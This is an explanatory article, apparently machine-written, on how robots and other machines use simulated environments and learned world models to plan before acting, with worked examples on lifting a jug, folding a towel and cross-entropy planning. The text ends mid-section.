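# Simulated environments for AI planning and deliberation before physical action

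## What does it mean to test an action in simulation before taking it?

Testing an action in simulation means using a computer model of a machine's surroundings to predict the action's outcome before the machine carries it out. Robot arms and self-driving cars can both work this way. The model may be a program that engineers wrote from the equations of motion, or a neural network trained on recordings to predict how scenes change. The machine runs several possible actions through the model and compares the predicted outcomes before moving.

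Take a robot arm that has to lift a full jug of water from a table and set it on a shelf. Its cameras and joint sensors supply an estimate of the *state*: where the jug stands, how the gripper sits on the handle, how much water is inside. An *action* is a command to the motors, such as raising the wrist at a certain speed. The arm may already have a *policy*, a rule or network that maps what the sensors observe directly to an action. A *world model* does a different job. Given a state and an action, it predicts the next state. (The term normally means a learned model. A *physics engine*, in which programmers have written out the equations of motion and contact, does the same job by calculation.)

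A *rollout* is one simulated run of the whole lift, produced by feeding each predicted state back into the model along with the next action. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) uses "rollout" only for imagined sequences and calls a sequence of real events a "trajectory". The distinction matters when comparing the two.

To choose between rollouts, the planner also needs a *goal score*, a number that rates how good or bad each predicted run is. Suppose, for illustration, that the score adds 1 point for every second and 20 points for every litre spilled, so that lower is better. The model predicts that a fast lift takes two seconds and spills 0.4 litres, for a score of 10. It predicts that a slow lift takes five seconds and spills nothing, for a score of 5, so the planner picks the slow lift.

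The arm first raises the jug by only a centimetre, and the force sensor in the wrist registers more weight than the state estimate implied. The planner then makes a new plan from the corrected state, which is called *replanning*. Control engineers use the term *model-predictive control* for the full cycle of planning a short sequence of actions, executing the first part, observing the result and planning again.

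### Planning, training and testing

A simulated jug can serve three different purposes. Discussions of robot simulation often confuse them, understandably, since the same software may serve all three. *World Model for Robot Learning*, a survey by Hou, Li and colleagues of work up to March 2026, includes planning, policy learning and evaluation among the current uses of learned world models.

In *planning at decision time*, the simulation runs when the arm is already in front of the real jug. Alver and Precup (2022), in *A Look at Value-Based Decision-Time vs. Background Planning Methods Across Different Settings*, define it as a computation whose output is one action for the current state. The planner runs its model forward from the machine's current state, picks an action, and repeats the process at the next state. In the methods they study, the planner uses the simulated experience only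 to select that action.

Training a policy in simulation happens earlier, perhaps months before the arm meets a real jug. The arm lifts millions of simulated jugs of all weights and shapes, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy until it rarely spills. When the real jug appears, no simulation needs to run. The policy takes the camera image and produces a motor command within milliseconds. In Alver and Precup's version, which they call background planning, simulated experience gradually improves an estimate of how much reward each action will bring in each state, and choosing an action is then a quick look-up.

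Testing a finished policy before release uses the simulation to look for failures. *DreamTest* (2026) shows how much this differs from training, even when the underlying model is the same. It starts from the kind of world model found in Dreamer, a family of agents that learn their behaviour from imagined episodes. Dreamer does not predict whether an already trained agent would fail in a particular set-up, so *DreamTest* adapts the model to start from a description of the environment, imitate the trained agent's actions, and predict how the episode ends. For the jug, a tester might specify a wet handle, a low shelf and a jug filled to the brim, and ask whether the arm would drop it. The prediction goes to an engineer rather than to the arm's controller.

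Planning at decision time is the core of the subject because it is the only use of simulation in which a simulated outcome determines the next physical action. Training prepares a policy to make these decisions, and testing checks whether the machine is ready to make them.

The uses also differ in the damage a wrong simulation does. Alver and Precup point out that when a neural network learns from simulated experience, bad predictions from an early, inaccurate version of the model can permanently harm the network's learning. A decision-time planner that learns its value estimates only from real experience avoids this problem, because a bad rollout spoils one choice without changing the estimates. But that choice can still do permanent physical damage, such as a broken jug.

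### Reactive and deliberative action

The best-known recent account of the contrast between acting at once and simulating first is *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, by the computer scientist Yann LeCun (2022). It describes two ways a machine can get from perception to action, Mode-1 and Mode-2, by analogy with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's fast "System 1" and slow "System 2". The position paper explains the steps unusually clearly, but it reports no experiment, so it is not evidence that such a machine works well.

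Mode-1 is reactive. An encoder turns the sensor readings x into a compact description of the state, s₀ = Enc(x), and the policy turns that into an action, a₀ = A(s₀), without using the world model. The policy can be a large network with access to a memory of earlier states, and many of the most capable robot policies are reactive. Hou and colleagues put most vision-language-action models in this category. These networks take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. Hou and colleagues say they often struggle with long tasks and with small errors that compound.

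Mode-2 is deliberative, and goes through a cycle:

1. The encoder estimates the current state s₀, as before.
2. A module that LeCun calls the actor proposes a whole sequence of actions, a₀ to a_T.
3. The world model predicts the states that would follow, one from the next: sₜ₊₁ = Pred(sₜ, aₜ).
4. A cost module scores every predicted state, and the sum of these costs is the goal score for the sequence.
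5. The actor revises the sequence to bring the total down, and steps 3 to 5 repeat until the cost is low. Many search methods can do this.
6. The machine executes the first action, or the first few, and the cycle starts over from a new observation.
7. A memory stores the states and their costs, so that a part of the cost module can later learn to predict long-term costs without a full rollout.

This is model-predictive control, as LeCun acknowledges, but with a learned model and a partly learned cost instead of ones written by engineers. A reactive system can only learn how a different action would change the cost by trying that action in the world, which LeCun calls "slow and potentially dangerous". In Mode-2, the system can use the model to predict the change instead. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023), a set of notes on the same architecture, distinguishes it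 from ordinary reinforcement learning (learning by trial, error and reward) because predicting a future cost requires no real action.

Deliberation is slow in LeCun's design because each decision requires running the world model repeatedly over many steps. The machine also has only one world model, which can serve one task at a time. The paper therefore includes a way to turn deliberate skill into reflex. The machine first solves a task by planning, in Mode-2, and then trains its policy to produce an action close to the one that planning found. After enough jugs, the arm can lift the next one in Mode-1, without planning. The trained policy can also supply the first guess for a new round of planning, which shortens the search. Since the same machine can use both modes, a practical system has to decide when a situation is unfamiliar or risky enough to justify the slower one.

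### From small-scale models to video models

The idea predates the computers that now carry it out. In *The Nature of Explanation*, the Cambridge psychologist Craik (1943) proposed that thought works by modelling. Craik suggested that an organism with a "small-scale model" of the world in its head could "try out various alternatives, conclude which is the best of them" and react to situations before they arose. The main example was an engineer, who can establish by reasoning that a bridge will bear a train instead of building one bridge after another and sending a train over each. Craik saw the same process in machines of the day, including Kelvin's tide predictor, which used pulleys and levers to add up oscillations and forecast the height of the sea. The predictor could do this without looking like a tide because it worked in the same way in the respects that mattered.

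Control engineers developed the practice independently. According to LeCun, models that predict the next state from the current state and a candidate action have been standard in optimal control since the 1950s. Industry began adopting model-predictive control in the 1970s, and Richalet and colleagues described how it was applied to industrial processes in 1978. It worked well in chemical plants because temperatures and pressures there change slowly enough for a computer to plan between adjustments.

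The plants had a reasonably simple process to model, which a robot in a kitchen does not. Around 1990, two researchers worked on machines that would learn the model themselves. *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* (Sutton, 1990) presented Dyna, a design that alternates between acting in the world and practising on a learned model of it. In a small maze of 47 squares that has since become a standard demonstration, an agent that learns only from real steps needs about 25 runs to find a near-optimal route, while one that adds 50 simulated updates after each real step needs about three.

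Also in 1990, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed pairing two neural networks, one to predict what the environment would do and the other, a controller, to learn from those predictions. Networks at the time could not do this with camera images. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) with the first success at scale on raw pixels. One network compressed each video frame into a short list of numbers, called a *latent state*. Another learned to predict the next latent state, and a small controller chose the actions. In one experiment, Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller entirely inside a learned imitation of VizDoom, a research version of the shooting game Doom, and the controller then played the actual game without further training. They first had to make the imitation noisier because agents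 had learned to exploit its flaws.

That experiment trained a policy beforehand and did not plan at decision time, but it showed that a learned world could substitute for the original. Large video generators have since expanded what such a world can contain. Hou and colleagues attribute the current revival of world models to these generators and to reinforcement learning, and report that most practical world models in robotics now predict images directly. They count a system as a world model only if it predicts how the future *changes with the robot's action*. A realistic clip of an arm lifting a jug is of little use to a planner if the clip looks the same whatever the motors do.

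In *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026) goes further and argues that world models should predict only abstract descriptions, not images. He lists world simulators, digital twins (simulated copies of a particular real place or machine) and video generators among the things that world models should not be. The 2022 paper had called the world model a kind of "simulator" of the relevant aspects of the world, so the disagreement is mostly about how much a simulation should depict and doesn't affect the case for predicting before acting.

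### The case for simulating first, and its condition

A simulated spill uses only computing time, so the planner can compare many ways of lifting the same full jug, whereas a physical arm can lift it for the first time only once. This matters most where harm is irreversible. LeCun's example is a self-driving car, which might need thousands of trials to learn by reinforcement that taking a bend too fast ends badly. A car with a model of skidding could predict this without first running off the road. As Oh explains, a world model also keeps knowledge of how things behave separate from any one goal, so engineers can switch an arm that has learned about jugs from lifting to pouring by changing the goal score, without teaching it again how water moves.

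Testing an action in simulation works only if the simulation is accurate about what matters for the choice, though it can be wrong about other things. In the jug example, the fast lift actually spills 0.4 litres. A model that predicts 0.3 is wrong by a quarter, but it gives the fast lift 8 points against 5 for the slow one, so the planner still correctly chooses the slow lift. The planner would switch to the fast lift only if the predicted spill fell below 0.15 litres. Getting the jug's colour wrong wouldn't affect the choice. But if the model wrongly represented the jug as half empty, the planner would choose the fast lift, even if the model rendered every reflection perfectly.

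Alver and Precup use the notion of a *value-equivalent* model, in which any policy that is best inside the model also achieves the best possible result in the real environment. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* likewise evaluates a model's error by its effect on planning rather than by its statistical fit. In *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber say less formally that the model in their own experiment must be accurate enough for its purpose and complete enough for the problem at hand.

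What a model must get right depends on the task, so a model good enough for lifting may be useless for pouring. Craik warned that any working model must break down somewhere because it differs from the thing it imitates. Even with a faultless model of water, a planner cannot be sure whether a lift will spill if the jug is opaque and the camera cannot show how full it is. LeCun distinguishes this uncertainty, which comes from an incomplete view of the state, from randomness in the world and defects in the model. The planner can still allow for it by simulating each lift at several water levels and choosing the slow one because it spills nothing at any of them.

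## What kinds of simulated environment can a machine use?

A towel is harder to simulate than a jug because it has no fixed shape. It sags, wrinkles and presses against itself, and every fold hides part of it from the cameras. Folding a towel is therefore a useful task for comparing the simulated environments available to a robot. Many recent environments combine hand-written equations with learned models. The choice of environment affects how many rollouts a planner can run and what errors those rollouts are likely to contain.

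### Physics engines

A physics engine starts from a description of the scene: the shape and mass of every object, the joints of the robot, and the friction and stiffness of the materials. Its input is a set of motor commands, and its output is the position and velocity of everything in the scene a small time step later. Each step goes roughly as follows:

1. Add up the known forces f on every part, such as gravity, the pull of the motors and the tension in the cloth.
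2. Find the places where objects touch or overlap.
3. Calculate the contact forces λ that stop objects from passing through one another.
4. Find the new velocities v′ from M(v′ − v) = Δt(f + Jᵀλ), then move each part accordingly. Here M holds the masses, v the old velocities and Δt the length of the step, while Jᵀ converts each contact force into its effect on the moving parts.

The *contact solver* handles step 3. At every contact point, the gap g between two surfaces and the force λₙ pushing them apart must satisfy g ≥ 0, λₙ ≥ 0 and g·λₙ = 0. This means surfaces cannot overlap, they can push but not pull, and they push only when they touch. The sideways force from friction can be at most μλₙ, where μ is the friction coefficient. The forces also depend on each other. For example, pressing on the top layer of a folded towel changes the force on every layer below. The solver has to find all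 the forces together, usually by repeated approximation. MuJoCo, an engine popular in robotics research, relaxes the conditions and lets objects overlap very slightly, which makes the problem easier to solve but leaves contacts a little springy.

Physics engines commonly represent cloth as a grid of particles joined by springs that resist stretching and bending. To model a towel as a grid of 50 by 50 particles, an engineer has to supply the towel's weight and thickness, the stiffness of the springs, and the friction of the towel against the table, the gripper and itself. Some of these values are easy to measure. If the towel starts to slide when the engineer tilts the tabletop to 22 degrees, the coefficient of static friction between the towel and the table is the tangent of that angle, about 0.4.

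A wrong value of μ can change the outcome of a fold. Suppose the towel weighs 300 grams and presses on the table with 2.9 newtons. With a μ of 0.4, it stays in place against a sideways pull of up to 1.2 newtons. If the engineer had entered 0.2, the simulated towel would start to slide at 0.6 newtons. A gripper pulling sideways with 1 newton would then drag the simulated towel across the table but would not move the real one.

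Time steps of about two milliseconds are common, which means 500 steps per simulated second. A desktop computer can usually simulate an arm and a few rigid objects faster than real time at this step length, and engines written for graphics processors run thousands of copies of a scene at once. Cloth is slower to simulate. In the example towel, which has particles of 0.12 grams and springs with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, a simple update rule becomes unstable if the steps are longer than about 0.7 milliseconds. More elaborate rules allow longer steps, but each step takes more computation.

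The main drawback of hand-built simulators is the human work they require. Yixuan Wang, who builds learned alternatives, writes in Robohub's *Interactive world simulator for robot policy training and evaluation* (2026) that engineers must model shapes, contacts, friction and deformation by hand for each new task, and that the result often still differs too much from reality for policies to transfer. But engineers can inspect everything in the simulation. If a simulated fold slips, they can look up the force at each contact and see why.

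### Digital twins and reconstructed scenes

An engineer can also start from a real place instead of an empty scene. A digital twin uses new measurements to match the place as it changes, so if someone moves a laundry basket, the simulated basket has to move too. A scene reconstructed from a single scan gradually goes out of date.

*3D Gaussian splatting* reproduces a room's appearance by fitting many coloured, semi-transparent blobs to photographs, so that a computer can draw the room from new angles. The blobs have no weight or stiffness, so a robot could look around a laundry room made this way but couldn't fold anything in it until someone added physical properties. Runway, a company with a competing video model, notes in *accelerating robot policy evaluation* that PolaRiS, a framework based on splatting, requires scanning, reconstruction and manual set-up of the objects. NVIDIA's *SimFoundry*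 builds scenes automatically and adds "digital cousins", variants of the original scene that help policies handle unfamiliar objects.

World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes a longer pipeline, which it calls real-to-sim-to-real. World Labs builds 3D world models and acquired the robot simulation company SceniX in July 2026. The team first records the robot, its sensors, the surroundings, the objects and some demonstrations of the task, and reconstructs them as an interactive scene. It then sends the same sequence of commands to the real and simulated robots and compares the results. Neither robot corrects its movements during this *open-loop* test, so an error in the simulated friction or weight appears as a difference in the objects' final positions. Once the results agree, the team varies the lighting, clutter, object positions, physical properties and camera angles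 to produce thousands of versions of the scene for training and testing policies.

A scan of the towel would show its size and visible surface, but not its weight, its friction or whatever lies under a fold. Replaying a real fold in the simulation would help with these. If the simulated hem lands three centimetres beyond the real one, the simulated cloth is wrong in some way, though several combinations of stiffness and friction could produce the same error. World Labs acknowledges that shape, weight and friction may be uncertain and that cables and packaging deform in ways simple models miss. To address this, it combines different modelling techniques according to the task, but the technology is proprietary and the company doesn't say how fast it runs.

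The company reports that policies trained only in these scenes worked on real robots for an hour at a time without help, on five tasks including routing a power cord around a refrigerator and moving test tubes. This is good evidence that the scenes capture much of the relevant physics. It is weaker evidence about rare failures, because a robot that fails once an hour on average still has about a 37% chance of completing any given hour without failing.

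### Latent world models

A latent world model predicts how a scene's latent state will change, as in Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom experiment. For a robot, the training data are recordings of what it sensed and did, often with a score for how well the task went.

*World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form of the prediction as p(zₜ₊₁:ₜ₊H, rₜ:ₜ₊H₋₁ | hₜ, aₜ:ₜ₊H₋₁). Given the history h of what the robot has seen and done, and a candidate sequence of H actions a, the model predicts the next H states z and the task scores r. The model gives probabilities because the same tug on a towel can have different results.

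The states z can be images, as they were in early work. Deep Visual Foresight, one of the systems that Wang, Cheng and colleagues review, predicted future pixels from a robot's actions and used those predictions to plan. PlaNet then predicted latent states instead, so a planner could compare futures without generating images of them. MuZero, a game-playing system, doesn't reconstruct its observations. It learns to predict only what its search uses, such as rewards and the value of a position.

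This approach doesn't require measuring the towel's friction. The model needs recordings of grippers handling towels and the commands they received. From these it can learn that a towel held by one corner hangs in a point. The training determines what the latent state retains. A model trained to reconstruct images will use some of its capacity to represent the towel's stripes. A model that only predicts whether the fold succeeds can leave them out, but it may be useless for a later task such as folding the towel with its label on the outside.

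Robots can gather some of this experience in a physics engine. *Simulation Distillation* trains a world model in simulation, then adjusts only its dynamics, the part that predicts change, using 15 to 30 minutes of real data. The robot uses the adjusted model to compare candidate actions as it works. The method improved precise manipulation and four-legged walking. In principle, a robot could learn what a good fold looks like from a crude cloth simulation, then use half an hour of data from a real towel to correct its predictions of how the cloth moves.

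Running speed depends on the size of the network, but the planner does not have to generate images and can process many action sequences in one batch. Latent states are lists of numbers, however, so a person cannot look at one and see that a corner of the fabric has come loose. Engineers can train a decoder to turn latent states back into pictures, but it may draw a tidy hem even when the state contains no information about the hem.

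### Video world models

Most video world models also predict latent states, but they then decode them into images. The Interactive World Simulator, which Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) present in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, shows how an action changes the next frame:

1. An encoder compresses the current camera image, 128 by 128 pixels, into a latent state.
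2. The program adds a block of random noise to the recent latent states, as a placeholder for the next one.
3. A network turns the noise into a prediction of the next state, based on the recent states and the robot's actions. The actions enter the network as numbers that scale and shift its internal signals, so a different command leads to a different prediction.
4. A decoder draws the predicted state as an image.
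5. The prediction joins the history, the oldest state drops out, and the process repeats with the next command.

Because the model builds on its own predictions, small errors can accumulate. Wang, Syed and colleagues add a little noise to the history during training so that the network learns to handle imperfect input. Their simulator also uses *consistency models*, which turn noise into a prediction in only a few passes, while other diffusion models need many.

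The model runs stably for more than 10 minutes at 15 frames per second on one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, but its accuracy was compared with real recordings over only 192 steps, or 19.2 seconds. For each real task, one person spent about six hours collecting roughly 600 short episodes, and training took around 18 hours on a single H200, a data-centre processor. Robohub reports that, in a rope task, the model distinguishes between a rope that enters a clip and one that swings past it, depending on the robot's movements.

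None of its tasks involves cloth, but the same method would need perhaps six hours of towel handling and no measurements of the towel. The model could learn what a towel looks like as it lifts, slides and drops, but it would have no explicit record of the layers inside a fold, so a hidden corner might reappear in the wrong place. Resolution is also a limit, because if the camera's view is 60 centimetres wide, each pixel covers almost 5 millimetres, more than the thickness of many hems.

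*Cosmos 3* (2026) applies the idea on a much larger scale. NVIDIA built this family of models, with 4 to 64 billion parameters, to handle text, images, video, sound and actions in one network. It describes most actions as a change in position and orientation. If Tₜ₋₁ and Tₜ are the gripper's position and orientation at two successive moments, the action is ΔTₜ = Tₜ₋₁⁻¹Tₜ, the movement from the first to the second. The network receives three numbers for the shift, six for the rotation and one for how far the gripper is open. Because this format leaves out motor settings, it also works for cars and human hands.

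To predict the outcome of a fold, Cosmos 3 takes the opening frames and the planned actions, with noise in place of the future frames. It removes the noise step by step while keeping the actions fixed, so the resulting video should show what those actions would cause. If the frames are known and the actions are noise, the same network infers which actions produced the video. If both are noise, it generates actions and their visible results together, serving as a world action model. All the frames in a clip influence each other, so Cosmos 3 needs the clip's full sequence of actions in advance, whereas the Interactive World Simulator accepts one command at a time. A clip can have up to 300 frames, or 12.5 seconds at 24 frames per second.

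Google DeepMind's Genie models are closer to video games. Genie 3 responds in real time at 24 frames per second in 720p and stays consistent for minutes, according to NeurIPS's *Keynote #9 Genie 3*. Genie 4 came out in October 2026, and *Genie 4 is now available* (Rivas and Kumar, 2026) announced wider access for subscribers in November. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *谷歌世界模型Genie 4似乎很强，但只能撑2分钟？* (2026) that Genie 4 can keep a scene coherent for up to two minutes, twice as long as the public version of Genie 3. Genie 4 also predicts sound together with the picture. Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, helps plan events, such as smoke and sprinklers following a kitchen fire.

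Genie's worlds run without a game engine, as a Genie researcher explains in Google's *Ask a Techspert*, so there is no table of masses or contacts to check. Users steer with keys and typed instructions. They could type a request for a laundry room and a towel, but key presses do not specify how far a gripper should close. These worlds are therefore better suited to practising navigation or meeting varied situations than to choosing a robot arm's next movement.

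### Hybrids with explicit 3D structure

A video model has to learn from flat images that two camera views show the same object. Hybrid systems avoid this by predicting changes in a three-dimensional scene and then rendering the camera views from it. Wang, Chou and colleagues built one such system, the 3D World Simulator, and describe it in *Hybrid Particle-Voxel Dynamics for Multimodal 3D World Simulation* (2026).

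Three fixed cameras and two on the robot's wrists supply a *point cloud*, a set of up to 300,000 coloured points in space. Touch sensors on the fingertips can add more points. An encoder sorts the points into *voxels*, the cells of a 3D grid, and compresses them into a coarser grid with eight numbers per cell. A second network predicts the next grid from the last few grids and the robot's action. A decoder turns the predicted grid back into fine particles, each with a coloured blob attached for Gaussian splatting, so the program can draw the scene from any angle. The program can also predict what the touch sensors will register at the matching place on the object.

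The grid avoids the need to track particles. Many earlier 3D models predict how each particle moves, which requires matching each particle from one moment to the next. This is difficult when a towel folds over and hides half of its surface. Voxels stay in fixed places, so the network always has a consistent target to predict. But the compressed cells are coarse, at roughly 16 by 20 by 9 millimetres. Several layers of cloth can fit inside one cell, and its eight numbers have to encode them all.

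The simulator runs at more than 50 frames per second on an RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card one generation newer than the RTX 4090. Each task required about two hours of robot data, and each of the two networks took around 16 hours to train. In one of the six tasks, the robot folds a cloth. Its left gripper lifts a top corner, the right one slides along the edge to spread the cloth out, and then both make the fold. The model learns how the cloth responds from the recorded robot data, without being given values for weight or friction.

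The researchers also trained policies on simulated demonstrations of this task. They counted an attempt as a success if the robot grasped the edge and the cloth's outline overlapped enough with the target, so a towel with a crumpled inner layer could pass. The cloth policies used only cameras, so their results don't show that predicted touch helps with folding.

The 3D structure also makes the simulation easier to edit. Engineers can place the same predicted fold in another scanned room, or draw a different robot, without changing the prediction. The method assumes that everything complicated happens inside a small workspace, about 52 centimetres across in these experiments, and that the surroundings are static or easy to calculate. It learns contact from examples and has no solver to enforce it. On their project page, Wang, Chou and colleagues warn that "the cloth will look strange" if users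 push the arms to positions outside the training data.

The network also predicts a single next state, and its training penalises the squared error. If a towel might slip left or right, this training favours predicting an outcome somewhere in between, which may never occur. The Interactive World Simulator uses consistency models partly because they can represent several possible futures.

Frame rates that are comfortable for a person steering a simulated arm can be slow for a planner. Suppose a robot compares 100 ways of making the next fold by simulating each one for 20 frames. The 2,000 frames would take 133 seconds at 15 frames per second and 40 seconds at 50, unless the computer can run many simulations in parallel.

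| Kind | Speed | Data needed | Treatment of contact | Ease of inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics engine | Often faster than real time for rigid objects, slower for cloth | Measured shapes, masses, friction and stiffness; no training recordings | A solver calculates the forces | High: engineers can read every position and force |
| Digital twin or reconstructed scene | Depends on the simulator underneath | Scans of the real place, plus real runs for comparison | Often a solver, with properties matched to the real objects | High for visible shapes, lower for any learned parts |
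| Latent world model | Depends on the network; no images to draw | Recordings with actions, often with task scores | Learned, with no separate contact forces | Low: the states are lists of numbers |
| Video world model | Interactive World Simulator: 15 frames per second for over 10 minutes; Genie 3: 24 for minutes | About 6 hours per task for the Interactive World Simulator; far more for general models | Learned from how objects appear to move | Easy to watch, but forces and hidden surfaces are missing |
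| Hybrid with 3D structure | 3D World Simulator: over 50 frames per second | About 2 hours per task, with several depth cameras | Learned, with optional predictions of touch | Shapes are visible from any angle, but the rules of motion are not |

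## How does a system choose an action by simulating alternatives?

A planner needs three things: the current state s₀, a model f that predicts the next state, and a score J that rates a whole rollout. As with the jug, let a lower score be better. The planner looks for the sequence of H actions whose rollout scores lowest:

a₀*, …, a*_H₋₁ = argmin J(s₀, s₁, …, s_H), where sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ)

Every action must also stay within the machine's limits. H is the *horizon*, the number of actions the planner looks ahead.

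A physics engine, a latent model or a video model can serve as f. There are too many possible action sequences to simulate them all. A typical command for a robot arm has seven numbers: three for position, three for orientation and one for the gripper. If the planner tried only ten values for each number, there would be 10 million possible actions and 100 trillion possible sequences of two actions. Planning methods therefore differ mainly in how they choose which sequences to simulate.

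### Model-predictive control

Most of these methods run inside model-predictive control, the cycle of planning, executing the first part of the plan, observing and replanning. Each new search can use the rest of the previous plan as its first guess. The planner discards any alternative that breaks a limit on speed, force or position.

Engineers choose the horizon, which is how far ahead the system simulates, and the number of actions to execute before replanning. A long horizon allows plans whose early steps bring no visible progress, such as moving a cup out of the way before opening a drawer. But prediction errors accumulate over a long simulation, and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. Executing several actions before replanning gives the computer more time to plan, but the machine corrects its mistakes less often.

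### The cross-entropy method

The *cross-entropy method*, which goes back to a 1997 paper by Reuven Rubinstein, draws a batch of random plans, keeps the best few, draws the next batch from the region around them, and repeats.

Suppose a gripper at 0 cm must reach 12 cm in two moves of at most 8 cm each. The model simply adds each move to the gripper's position, and the score is the distance between the final position and 12 cm. For the first round, the planner draws each move from a bell curve with a mean of 4 cm and a spread (standard deviation) of 3 cm. Six plans might come out as in the left half of this table:

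| Round 1: moves (cm) | Predicted end | Miss | Round 2: moves (cm) | Predicted end | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5 | 7 | 5 | 5.2, 4.1 | 9.3 | 2.7 |
| **6, 4** | 10 | 2 | 5.9, 7.0 | 12.9 | 0.9 |
| 1, 3 | 4 | 8 | **5.4, 6.4** | 11.8 | 0.2 |
| **5, 8** | 13 | 1 | **6.1, 5.6** | 11.7 | 0.3 |
| 8, 1 | 9 | 3 | 4.8, 8.0 | 12.8 | 0.8 |
| 3, 2 | 5 | 7 | 5.6, 3.5 | 9.1 | 2.9 |

The planner keeps the two plans in bold. Their first moves, 6 and 5 cm, have a mean of 5.5 and a spread of 0.5. Their second moves, 4 and 8 cm, have a mean of 6 and a spread of 2. The planner draws the second round of plans from new curves with these means and spreads, and the best two miss by only 0.2 and 0.3 cm. Averaging them gives a first move of 5.75 cm and a second of 6 cm, with a predicted end at 11.75 cm.

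The gripper makes only the first move. Suppose a stiff joint stops it at 5.2 cm instead of 5.75 cm. The second move originally planned would leave it at 11.2 cm. The planner instead searches again from 5.2 cm, with one move left, and chooses a move of about 6.8 cm.

The method uses only the scores, so it works with any simulator, and a computer can simulate the plans in each batch in parallel. However, the method can narrow its search too soon. In the example, the spread of the first move fell from 3 cm to 0.5 cm in one round, so the planner would then almost never try a first move of 8 cm, however good it was. Practical planners therefore draw hundreds of plans and keep dozens. Averaging also causes problems when two very different plans are both good. If one plan passes a vase on the left and the other passes it on the right, their average goes through the vase.

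### V-JEPA 2-AC on real robot arms

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) used the cross-entropy method to control real robot arms with a latent world model, V-JEPA 2-AC. The model follows a design that LeCun, a co-author, proposed in 2022, in which it predicts representations of future scenes without generating images of them.

The team at Meta trained the model in two stages. First, an encoder learned from more than a million hours of internet video by predicting descriptions of regions hidden from it. The team then fixed the encoder's weights and trained a 300-million-parameter predictor to forecast the effects of actions, using under 62 hours of Franka arm video from the public DROID dataset and the gripper's recorded positions. The recordings had no labels for task or success, and the predictor didn't need them because a failed grasp also shows what an action does.

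To set a task, a person supplies a picture of the desired result. The encoder turns both this picture and the current camera image into a grid of 16 by 16 patches, with 1,408 numbers for each patch. The score for a candidate plan is

J = ‖P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_g‖₁

where P is the predictor, s the gripper's position, z the description of the current image and z_g the description of the goal. The symbol ‖·‖₁ stands for the *L1 distance*, the sum of the absolute differences between matching numbers. Planning means finding the actions whose predicted grid is closest to the goal's grid.

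The team limited each action to about 13 cm of movement because larger movements were rare in the training data. The predictions could still be well off. In one reaching test, the correct movement was 10 cm along one axis, but the best-scoring movement was only about 5 cm in that direction. Replanning after every action made up for this error, and the arm came within 4 cm of the target in all three reaching tests.

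The team then tried the model in two labs that did not appear in the training data. It compared V-JEPA 2-AC with Octo, a policy that imitates demonstrations, which it had fine-tuned on the whole of DROID. Each figure averages 20 attempts:

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
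| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

The arm did better at picking up and placing a cup than at merely grasping one. With twenty attempts, the difference could be due to chance, but the arm also had more help with the longer task. People had divided it into stages by supplying two intermediate pictures, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination. The planner chose movements towards the first picture for 4 actions, the second for 10 and the final picture for 4.

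Assran and colleagues also planned with an early version of NVIDIA's Cosmos, a video world model, after fine-tuning it on DROID. On one RTX 4090 graphics card, Cosmos took four minutes to choose an action from 10 rounds of 80 candidates. V-JEPA 2-AC evaluated 10 rounds of 800 in 16 seconds, making 500 predictions a second compared with about three for Cosmos. Planning the 18 actions of a pick-and-place task would take almost five minutes with V-JEPA 2-AC and 72 minutes with Cosmos.

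In the lab where the team tested both systems, Cosmos reached the target position in 80% of attempts but never managed to pick up and place an object. The comparison is a fair measure of how computationally demanding planning with large video models was at the time. It is a weaker measure of how well they could plan, because Cosmos considered a tenth as many candidate actions as the other system and nobody had previously reported using it to control a robot.

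V-JEPA 2-AC is not given the camera's position, so it has to infer from the image which way is "left" or "forward" for the arm. The team manually tried several camera positions before finding one that worked for every task.

### Improvements since V-JEPA 2-AC

*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026), Meta's successor to V-JEPA 2-AC, uses the same search and score with larger predictors and more data. The predictors have up to 8 billion parameters and learned from 6,692 hours of recorded actions, more than 100 times as much as V-JEPA 2-AC had. The recordings come from 23 datasets and 12 kinds of robot. RoboJEPA plans towards a single picture of the final result, with no intermediate pictures. On a real Franka arm, larger models succeeded more often at grasping, lifting and placing objects. Models with at least 2 billion parameters kept the gripper closed after a grasp, whereas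 smaller ones often opened it by accident and dropped the object.

*Slot-JEPA* (2026) organises its predictions around objects. In the REALM manipulation environment, it completed 86.1% of tasks, compared with 35.2% for a planner based on V-JEPA 2.1, a newer version of Meta's model. On tasks that involved placing an object, it completed 76.7%, while the V-JEPA 2.1 planner completed none.

The score has changed less. According to *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (2026), engineers have written it by hand, after training, for every model of this type in use. The paper proposes replacing the distance with a learned estimate of how probable the goal is, given the candidate actions. A test in *Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning* (2026), which builds on the weights of V-JEPA 2-AC, illustrates the problem. A cup stands in front of a closed drawer, and the goal picture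 shows the drawer open. The arm has to deal with the cup first, but doing so doesn't open the drawer, so it may barely improve the score in a short rollout.

### Gradient descent through the model

Rather than guess at random, a planner that simulates with a neural network can compute how the score would change if each action changed slightly, and adjust the actions accordingly. This works because the network's calculations are differentiable.

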